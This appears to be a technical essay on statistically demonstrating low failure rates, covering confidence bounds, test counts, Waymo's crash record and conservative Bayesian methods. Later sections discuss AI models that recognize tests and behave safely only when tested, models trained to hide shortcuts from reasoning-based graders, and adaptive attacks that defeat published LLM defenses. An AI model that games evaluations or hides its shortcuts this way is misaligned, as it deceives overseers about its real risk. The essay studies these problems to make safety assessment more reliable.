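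The formula puts the mean above the 95th percentile when R is greater than about 220. But the formula gives some weight to values of p above 1, which are impossible. Counting those values as 1, as the last row does, moves the crossing point to about 270. This cap matters more when the median is higher. With a median of 1 in 10,000, the capped mean never exceeds the 95th percentile.

When uncertainty is moderate, requiring the mean to stay within the limit is equivalent to requiring a fairly low confidence level. In the calculation by Bloomfield and colleagues, the mean exceeds the limit of 1 in 100 once confidence in that limit falls below about 67%. The 70% confidence that IEC 61508 requires for hardware data would only just keep the mean within the limit. However, in Bloomfield and colleagues' experiment with experts, the main group's mean was right at the limit even though the group was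 about 90% confident in that limit.

Bloomfield and colleagues think this supports a habit among safety assessors. When the evidence points to one level of the standard but doubts remain, assessors give credit only for the next level down, which is ten times less demanding. When the case rests mainly on expert judgment and having followed an approved process, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reducing the claim by two levels.

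### Whether only expected harm matters

Suppose system A is known to fail on 1 in 10,000 requests. System B is 99% likely never to fail and 1% likely to fail on 1 in 100 requests. The mean failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for both, so the next request is equally likely to fail with either. Over a million requests, each has 100 expected failures.

Someone who wants to minimize expected harm has no reason to prefer either A or B. But if a rule requires 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 20,000, B passes and A fails. B would still pass if its bad version failed on every request, which would raise its mean to 1 in 100, because a percentile rule doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% can be. According to this argument, a regulator should drop y, include all uncertainty in the mean, and limit the mean.

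The argument works for a single decision if harms are additive, nobody can learn more before or after deployment, and the assessor's probabilities are reliable enough to average. Its critics dispute all three conditions.

If a harm is reversible, a developer can watch B and withdraw it as soon as it starts to fail. If that takes five failures, B's expected total is 0.05 failures, because there is only a 1% chance that it is the bad version. A keeps failing at its usual rate. In this case, uncertainty about B does fairly little harm, and the mean overstates B's risk. But if the first failure is a catastrophe, withdrawing B comes too late to prevent it.

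Even when harm is irreversible, the uncertain system can be the safer one. Over 10,000 requests, A has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while B has a chance of about 1%. If one failure would be a disaster, B is much safer over that period, even though their mean failure probability per request is the same. Bishop and colleagues warn that a figure suitable for a single demand cannot simply be reused to calculate the chance of surviving many. For catastrophic harms, it therefore seems better to set the limit for a whole deployment than for each request.

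Waiting for evidence can also be more valuable for one system than for another with the same mean harm. Suppose a deployment would bring 20 units of benefit now, or 19 after a month of testing, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. System C has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would certainly cause a disaster, and tests would find the flaw nine times out of ten. Releasing C now has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10. Testing first and cancelling the release if the flaw is found raises the expected value to about 17.8. System D also has a 1% chance of disaster, but the risk comes entirely from unpredictable events after release, so testing could not help and waiting would only lose one unit of benefit. Someone who compares only mean harm would treat C and D the same. A defender of expected harm can fairly answer that the calculation for C is itself an expected value, so it supports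 comparing more options rather than using a percentile.

Other critics object to averaging over the possible values of an uncertain risk at all. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on one with an unknown mix. Many prefer the known urn whichever color they bet on, although no single estimate of the unknown mix could make the unknown urn the worse choice for both colors. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. Applied to safety, it would favor a well-understood risk over a poorly understood one with the same mean. Taken too far, it would lead a regulator to choose a known risk of 1 in 1,000 over an uncertain one that averages 1 in 2,000, and so accept more expected deaths.

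A more practical reason to distrust the mean is that it depends heavily on the part of the curve that assessors know least about. In the lognormal example, the top 5% of the curve accounts for about 40% of the mean when R is 10, and about 98% when R is 1,000. Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating such extremes. Two assessors could agree on everything up to the 95th percentile and still have means that differ a hundredfold. A percentile rule avoids that dispute because it ignores the values above the chosen percentile, but those values could be the most damaging.

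A rule on the mean and a 95% rule also create different incentives to collect data. Before a test, an assessor expects the mean to stay the same on average, because possible good and bad results balance out. Under a rule on the mean, a developer whose mean is just below the limit therefore gains nothing from testing and could lose its approval. Under a 95% rule, the same developer will often fail at first because its curve is too wide, and it needs good test results to narrow it. This incentive ends once the developer passes, so a regulator would still need to require some tests.

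British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study group on computers in the UK nuclear industry discussed also requiring operators to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that they had achieved this, which would make the search for evidence a duty in itself. Nobody had formally adopted the idea by 2011, but the UK's nuclear safety principles, reissued in 2006, require independent "confidence-building". A team with no ties to the supplier must check the finished software, and there must be an independent assessment of the test program.

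On balance, a rule on the mean seems the better basis for severe harms, because the mean reflects even a small chance of a very dangerous system. Adding a percentile requirement would still be useful, because it gives developers a reason to test and depends less on guesses about the far tail.

### Severity and the cost of a wrong rejection

If a rule does use a confidence level, the right y depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let A be the average loss from approving a system whose risk is above the limit, and R the average loss from rejecting one whose risk is below it. If y is the assessor's posterior confidence, approval has an expected loss of (1 − y)A and rejection has an expected loss of yR. Approval is the better choice when

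y ≥ A / (A + R)

A level of 95% makes sense if a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. A level of 99% implies a ratio of 99, and 70% a ratio of about 2.3. Few rules include these ratios, but anyone who picks a confidence level for a deployment decision is implicitly choosing one.

The formula also shows how y should rise with severity. If 95% is right for one harm, the level for a harm ten times worse should be about 99.5%, assuming the loss from rejection is the same. Tightening x alone would not be enough, because the remaining 5% doubt could still account for most of the mean. If a wrong approval is a million times as bad as a wrong rejection, y should be at least 99.9999%, a level no assessor could credibly claim for a complex system.

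One response is to divide such a claim between separate safeguards. At Sizewell, a weaker claim about the software was acceptable because there was a hardware backup. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed one limit on how often a reactor's fuel melts and another on how often a melt leads to a large release. It doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that melting was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, given the possibility of earthquakes and sabotage. Two modest claims can together support a strong one, but only if the same event is unlikely to defeat both safeguards. If the claim can't be divided this way, refusing approval is the better choice under the formula.

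Wrong rejections can be common, and they are easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits that a rejected system would have brought. Suppose a developer must show that p is below 1 in 1,000 by running tests without any failures, and the true rate is 1 in 5,000, one-fifth of the limit. At 95% confidence the developer needs 2,995 tests, and the system will fail at least one of them 45% of the time. At 99% confidence it needs 4,602 tests, and the system will fail at least one 60% of the time. If the system would help doctors diagnose patients, rejecting it deprives sick people of that help. Rejection may also send users to a competitor's more dangerous model.

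Wrongly rejecting a system often mainly delays its deployment, since the developer can improve it or gather more evidence and apply again. Allowing restricted use can reduce the harm from a wrong rejection further. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional rating that reflects the initial uncertainty, then raising the rating after a period of operation. They compare this with the practice of using off-the-shelf software at first only where safety does not depend on it. The risk analysis has to include the greater danger during the trial period. The approach suits harms that appear early and the developer can reverse, but it offers little protection against a model that behaves well until it has wider access.

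## How much testing a claim requires

The limit x and the confidence level y determine the minimum amount of testing needed to support a claim. The calculation is simple if the tests represent real use, their results are independent and the grader catches every failure. AI tests often violate all three conditions, so a result with no observed failures usually supports a weaker claim than the one calculated.

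### The bound after few or no failures

If a system fails on a fraction p of requests, it gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound U is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 1 − y:

(1 − U)^n = 1 − y

U = 1 − (1 − y)^(1/n)

When n is large, this is very close to −ln(1 − y)/n, which comes to 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

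The same result supports many other claims. Littlewood (2007) points out in *Limits to Dependability Assurance* that the 4,602 clean tests that support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence also support 1 in 2,000 at 90%, or about 1 in 6,700 at 50%. The evidence supports any limit, however strict, at some level of confidence. A developer who sets the limit and confidence level after seeing the result can choose the pair that sounds best.

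If k tests fail, U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 1 − y:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 1 − y

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

The usual error bar assumes a bell curve, which makes it inaccurate for rare failures. After one failure in 10,000 tests, it gives a 95% upper bound of 2.6 in 10,000 instead of 4.7. After no failures, it has zero width, as if the tests had proved the system perfect. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this criticism of three well-known estimates of how far driverless cars must travel to demonstrate their safety. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) raises a similar objection to AI evaluations that rely on the central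 limit theorem (CLT), the usual justification for the bell curve. When failures are rare, even a few thousand tests can be too few to justify using the bell curve.

The table gives the approximate number of tests each limit requires. The costs are for the column with no failures at 95% confidence, and assume that a short exchange costs 1 cent if another model grades it or $5 if an expert reads it.

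| Limit | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 470 | $3 | $1,500 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | $30 | $15,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | $300 | $150,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | $3,000 | $1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | $30,000 | $15 million |
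| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | $300,000 | $150 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | $3 million | $1.5 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | $30 million | $15 billion |

### The infeasibility results

The best-known arguments that testing cannot show extreme reliability are about systems that take as long to test as to use. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so to see a single failure, testers would on average have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

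Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of fixes. If that trend continued exactly, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If they failed independently, three fairly reliable versions would make an extremely reliable system. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A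 year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Someone who then assumed independence would estimate a failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of a model's refusals, an input filter and an output filter makes the same assumption, which may be wrong because one clever prompt may get past all three.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight controls don't work this way, but some AI risks do. For example, if an AI agent has to decide once a month whether to approve a large payment, a developer can simulate thousands of those decisions in an afternoon.

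Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an assessor with no prior opinion sees a system run for T hours without failing. The probability that it will last another t hours is then

T / (T + t)

If its failure-free operation so far is the only evidence, a system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. To expect even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an assessor must already have observed a billion such hours. An assessor who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing, based on other evidence.

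Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, so the hours of testing before the fix no longer count in full. Littlewood and Strigini thought that the only way to be confident in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time. Retraining a language model after a failure probably carries more of this risk than fixing a line of code, because it can change the model's behavior on unrelated requests.

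According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at its strictest level, while also stating that the method can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For a system that acts only on demand, that level allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and showing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 tests without a failure. The limit for a system that runs continuously is 1 failure in 100 million hours, which would take about 34,000 years of failure-free testing on one copy to show with the same confidence.

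Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set one numerical limit for all software. What testing can show depends on the system and the budget. They added that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader now mattered more. The same applies to language models. At a cent a test, a large developer could afford the tests in every row of the table, but few people would believe a claimed failure rate of one in a billion based on three billion automatically graded prompts.

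### Driverless cars and Waymo's record

Driverless cars are a rare case in which such a calculation can be compared with later experience. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

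Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. However, Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Even if nobody had died, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which only matches the national average.

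The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because they are more common. Waymo's figures imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The table applies the few-failure formula to these counts. All rates are crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Crashes | 95% upper bound | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 271.3 | 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
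| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo publishes two-sided 95% intervals, calculated by an exact method for small counts. For three crashes, that method gives about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. If the human rate is correct, Waymo's cars had 85% to 99% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each of the last three cities, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance. Waymo's rate in Los Angeles is clearly below the human rate. Austin is borderline, because its one-sided bound of 3/n is below the human rate but the upper end of a two-sided interval, 3.7/n or 0.175, is just above it.

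The record is also limited because it combines many software versions, leaves out freeways and comes from cities with little snow. Waymo labels a crash "unknown" in the serious-injury category if it cannot get the police report in time, so the count of three could be too low. An outside check on injury crashes, which are more common than serious-injury crashes, is reassuring. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

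This does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because they asked what a company could prove before release, and Waymo accumulated these miles after deciding, on other evidence, that its cars were safe enough to carry passengers. But Waymo's record does show that a large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. According to *Automated Driving System Safety*, RAND estimated that proving a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles.

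### What a strict rule costs a good system

When a rule allows no failures, wrong rejections are common even for a system ten times safer than required. Its failure rate is x/10, so it should fail 0.3 times on average over 3/x tests. The chance that it fails at least once is

1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%

At 99% confidence the developer needs 4.6/x tests, and the same system fails 37% of the time.

Allowing a few failures in a longer test reduces these wrong rejections. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing under each plan in the table.

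| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Rejected if ten times safer than required | Rejected if twice as safe as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/x | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 4.7/x | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 6.3/x | 3% | 61% |
| 17 | 25.5/x | Almost never | 10% |

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, allowing two failures instead of none takes about 3,300 extra tests and cuts the rejection rate for the very safe system from 26% to 3%. The extra tests seem well worth running when they are cheap. A system only twice as safe as required is far harder to recognize and needs about 25,500 tests for a 90% chance of passing.

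As with the reactor simulations, the developer has to choose the plan in advance.

### Inputs unlike real use

All these figures assume ideal conditions, which is one reason to calculate them first. If 2,000 perfect tests could not support a claim, 2,000 imperfect ones can't either. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, argues that checking a claim under the best possible conditions shows how overoptimistic it is.

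Suppose a share w of real requests are of a kind that the tests leave out. The tests reveal nothing about those requests, and in the worst case the system fails on all of them. After n clean tests, the most that a developer can say at 95% confidence is

p ≤ 3/n + w

If 1% of users write in languages that nobody tested, no amount of testing in other languages can support a limit below 1% without further argument. The developer could instead test each kind of request separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. That requires a good estimate of the operational profile. Such an estimate may not exist before release, and the profile can change afterwards.

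Tests can also be harder than real use. Developers often hire people to search for prompts that make a model misbehave, which can find dangers that random sampling would miss. But the share of those prompts that succeed does not measure the failure rate per request in real use, because the searchers chose them for their difficulty.

### Attackers who adapt

A determined attacker will try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 in 1,000, about 63% of attackers who try 1,000 times will succeed at least once.

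Even this can be optimistic, because real attackers also learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defenses for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The earlier tests had measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Once someone publishes an attack that works, the defense can fail nearly 100% of the time against anyone who copies it.

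For deliberate misuse, a better unit of exposure is a whole attack campaign by people with a stated level of skill, time and money. Evidence about campaigns takes a lot of work to gather. If 59 independent teams each spent a month attacking a model and all failed, the result would show with 95% confidence only that a campaign's chance of success is below 5%. This calculation assumes the teams are independent, but teams that have read the same papers are not fully independent.

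### Related prompts counted as independent

Suppose a test has 3,000 prompts, made by writing 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each. If a model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the developer has only 100 independent results. If the test then finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can come in runs. It adds one quantity, λ, the probability that the test after a failure also fails. The chance of n clean tests is

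(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

Setting λ equal to p brings back independent tests. When p is small and there are many tests, the expression is close to e^(−n(1 − λ)p), so the 95% bound becomes

U ≈ 3 / (n(1 − λ))

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of 10 on average, and the developer needs ten times as many tests. If λ is 1, the chance of a clean result is 1 − p however many tests the developer runs, so tests after the first provide no further evidence.

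An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest possible posterior confidence for someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. As clean results accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls toward zero, because a very long clean run becomes easier to explain by tests that all resemble one another than by a safe system. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they find that a clean record can justify less confidence than one with a few failures, presumably because scattered failures are evidence that the tests vary and can expose faults. These are worst-case results, and a developer can avoid much of the problem by writing more varied tests.

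The AI researcher Evan Miller recommended a simpler correction in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, so he groups related questions when calculating the error. On some popular tests, this makes the error bar more than three times as wide. Discarding about eight-ninths of the questions from a test of unrelated questions would widen its error bar by a similar factor.

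### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a car part in a laboratory, a language model may detect that a prompt looks artificial. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models are probably better at this.

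Recognition matters only if it changes behavior. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, while in the other tests it fails as often as in real use. The chance of a failure per test is then p(1 − r), and the 95% bound is

U ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If a model recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves safely in those, the developer needs ten times as many tests as for a model that recognizes none. A model that recognizes every test could pass any number of them and still be dangerous, so more tests of the same kind would not help. The developer would have to make the tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations, or look for evidence in the model's internals.

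### Graders that miss failures

If a grader catches only a share s of failures, the chance that a test produces a *recorded* failure is ps. A clean result at 95% confidence therefore shows that ps is below 3/n, so

p ≤ 3 / (ns)

With 3,000 clean tests and a grader that catches half of the failures, the bound is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The developer also has to estimate s. Suppose testers plant 20 known failures among the answers and the grader catches all 20. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the estimate of s and 2.5% in the test of the system. The developer can then claim that s is at least 0.025^(1/20), or about 83%, and the bound on p becomes about 4.4/n. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. A grader that catches every obvious set of bomb instructions may still miss dangerous advice hidden in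 a long chemistry answer.

A grader's reliability can also change during training. If a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally covers the model's written reasoning, the model may mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. If a grader who relies on that reasoning catches 90% of shortcuts before this training and 60% after, the bound for the same number of clean tests worsens from 3.3/n to 5/n. A developer who measured s before the training and reused the figure afterwards would be overconfident.

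When an assessor doubts the grader, good test results can lower confidence in the system. In a calculation Littlewood describes, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. After more than 17,000 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%. The perfect record makes it more likely that the grader is defective, and in this example an assessor who doubts the grader also has reason to doubt the system. Littlewood was unsure how often this would happen in practice, but found it hard to rule out. An easy precaution is to plant known failures among the tests and check that the grader catches them.

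Graders also flag harmless answers by mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers will flag about three in a 3,000-prompt test, so a zero-failure rule would reject even a perfect system 95% of the time. Somebody therefore has to review the flagged answers. But if nobody also reviews a sample of the unflagged ones, the process corrects only the errors that count against the developer.

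### Tuning a system to meet the limit

So far we have assumed that the developer settles on one system before testing it. Developers usually want to adjust the system and retest it until it passes, which makes a wrong pass more likely than the stated confidence level implies. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, all with a risk just over the limit, and gives each a fresh test that it has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one version passes is 64%.

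*Seldonian algorithms* build the limit into the training process and keep the test separate. Thomas and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, and named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines the unwanted behavior, a limit on it and an acceptable chance of error, δ. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
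2. Use one part to find the most useful version of the system that seems likely to pass.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound for that version. If the bound is above the limit, return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm returns a version that breaks the limit with probability at most δ, so y is 1 − δ in the frequentist sense. This guarantee depends on the algorithm being able to return nothing, and it no longer holds if a developer reruns the algorithm on the same data until it returns something.

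*Risk-controlling prediction sets*, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, suit a finished system with one adjustable setting. The method was first used with a classifier that gives a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, and can include more answers to reduce the chance of missing the right one. The same idea works for a chatbot with a filter that developers can make stricter.

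For example, suppose the limit is 1% and a developer has 3,000 representative requests with reliable labels. At a loose setting, 30 harmful answers get through, and the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%. At a medium setting, 20 get through and the bound is 0.97%. At a strict setting, 12 get through and the bound is 0.65%. Under this method, the developer chooses the loosest setting at which the bound is below the limit and stays below it at every stricter setting. Here, that is the medium setting.

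Trying several settings on the same data doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a stricter filter can never let more harm through. At the setting where the true risk is exactly 1%, a 95% bound will fall below 1% at most 5% of the time, and the method can choose a looser setting only if that happens. If a stricter setting could sometimes increase the risk, this argument would fail and the developer would need to correct for multiple tests.

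Researchers have begun to apply both approaches to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu and colleagues (2025) trained three small models with a Seldonian method. They made each model as helpful as possible while keeping its estimated harmfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit, and then ran a separate safety test. The harmfulness estimates came from another model trained on human judgments, so the guarantee covers actual harm only as far as those estimates are right.

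*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap between human and machine graders by using a small number of human ratings to calibrate an automatic toxicity score, so the limit applies to toxicity as people judge it. It also controls the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average, which is useful when a few very bad answers matter most.

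These methods still need the amount of data listed in the table of tests. With 3,000 labeled requests and 95% confidence, the lowest possible bound is about 1 in 1,000, so a developer who asks for 1 in 10,000 will get "No Solution Found" even if the system is perfect. The guarantee also applies only while new requests resemble those in the data. A filter tuned on last year's users may no longer meet its limit once attackers have studied it.

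## Supporting a claim beyond what was tested

It takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. A developer who has run only 10,000 may still be able to support the claim by drawing on other evidence about the system, extrapolating from its near misses, or testing an altered version that fails more often, though each approach replaces some tests with an assumption.

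### Starting from a belief that can be defended

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a probability curve over every possible value of p, the true failure rate. Few assessors could justify the whole curve, yet its details can determine the result. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 100,000, spreads the other 10% evenly over all values from 1 in 10,000 up to 1, and then sees 10,000 tests without a failure. The assessor's posterior confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 is above 99.999%. But the even spread put nearly all of the 10% on failure rates so high that the tests were almost certain to reveal them, and the assessor had no evidence for that choice.

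*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced with their worst-case calculation of mean risk, asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support. The method then considers every curve consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favorable result. Salako and Zhao describe the version for a claim that p is below a limit. With the same 90% belief and the same 10,000 clean tests, it has three steps:

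1. Place the 90% where it helps the claim least. It must all lie at or below 1 in 100,000. Within that range, a system at exactly 1 in 100,000 is the least likely to pass every test, with probability 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905.
2. Place the other 10% where it hurts most. A value below 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the claim, and a value far above it would probably have caused a failure. The worst place is just above 1 in 10,000, where a system passes with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.368.
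3. Combine them with Bayes' rule:

0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957

The assessor can therefore be at least 96% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. In general, if the assessor begins with confidence θ that p is at most some strict value g, then after n clean tests the least confidence in a looser limit x is

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n]

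In the example, the tests multiply the odds in favor of the claim by about 2.5, from 9 to 1 up to 22 to 1. An assessor who starts at even odds ends at about 2.5 to 1, a probability of only 71%.

| Initial confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Least confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% | None |
| 90% | 96% | 8,300 |
| 75% | 88% | 20,500 |
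| 50% | 71% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 21% | 57,100 |

Starting at 90% replaces about 22,000 of the 30,000 tests. But the initial belief also supplies most of the result, because the assessor was 90% confident in the claim before the first test. Someone who starts at 50% gains nothing and needs slightly more than 30,000 tests. (The two figures differ in meaning, since the 30,000 tests give a frequentist guarantee that uses no initial belief.)

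For a language model, the initial belief might come from an earlier version. If that version handled 300,000 representative requests without a failure, its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A developer who applies this bound to a new version assumes that retraining has not made the model worse at anything that matters. If the developer is only half sure of that, their case is close to the 50% row of the table.

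### When the tests may resemble one another

The calculation assumes that test results are independent. If an assessor doubts this, a long clean run can eventually lower confidence, as Salako and Zhao found, and the example shows by how much. Let φ be the assessor's initial probability that the results are positively correlated. In the worst case, all of φ belongs to a system just over the limit whose results are all alike, so that if it passes one test it passes every test. The least confidence becomes

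θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − x)^n + φ(1 − x)]

The table gives the result for an assessor who starts with 90% confidence. In the last column, this is confidence that the system has no faults.

| Clean tests | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, possibly no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
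| 30,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% | 94.7% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 81.8% | 47.3% | 94.7% |

With 5% doubt, confidence peaks just below 93% after about 22,000 tests, so no number of clean tests can raise it to 95%. With 1% doubt, the peak is about 98%, which is too low to support a claim at 99% confidence.

Confidence falls after the peak because even a good system, one that fails on 1 request in 100,000, has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests, while a system whose results are all alike is much more likely to pass. This fall depends on the pessimistic assumption that every good system fails at exactly that rate. If the assessor can defend some belief that the system is perfect, confidence levels off. But Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". For a language model, which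 nobody expects to be perfect, evidence that the tests differ from one another may be more useful than another 100,000 tests.

### From a limit to a period of use

A user may care less about p than about whether the system will run for the next year without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to this question with a formula for the lowest probability that the next m requests will all succeed. The formula accepts any number of stated beliefs about p and a test record that includes failures.

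For the assessor with a 90% belief and 10,000 tests without a failure, the formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 10,000 requests will all succeed. The guaranteed chance that the next million requests will all succeed is practically zero, because in the worst case even the good system fails on 1 request in 100,000, or about ten times in a million. If the assessor can also defend 50% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10 million, this guaranteed chance rises to about 47%.

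The worst case also depends on the claim. For the claim about the limit, the bad system has a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000. For a claim about the next 10,000 requests, the rate is about 1 in 12,000, because a slightly better system is more likely to pass the tests and then fail. So an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim. The extension still assumes independent results, and Salako and Muhammad cite the earlier work as evidence that small departures from independence can matter a lot.

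### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

A test without failures can still show how close a system came to failing. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first attempt might get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a particular request produces a harmful behavior its *elicitation probability*. They measure this probability for each request in a small test, then use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

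The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. For many kinds of data, the points should lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer requests.

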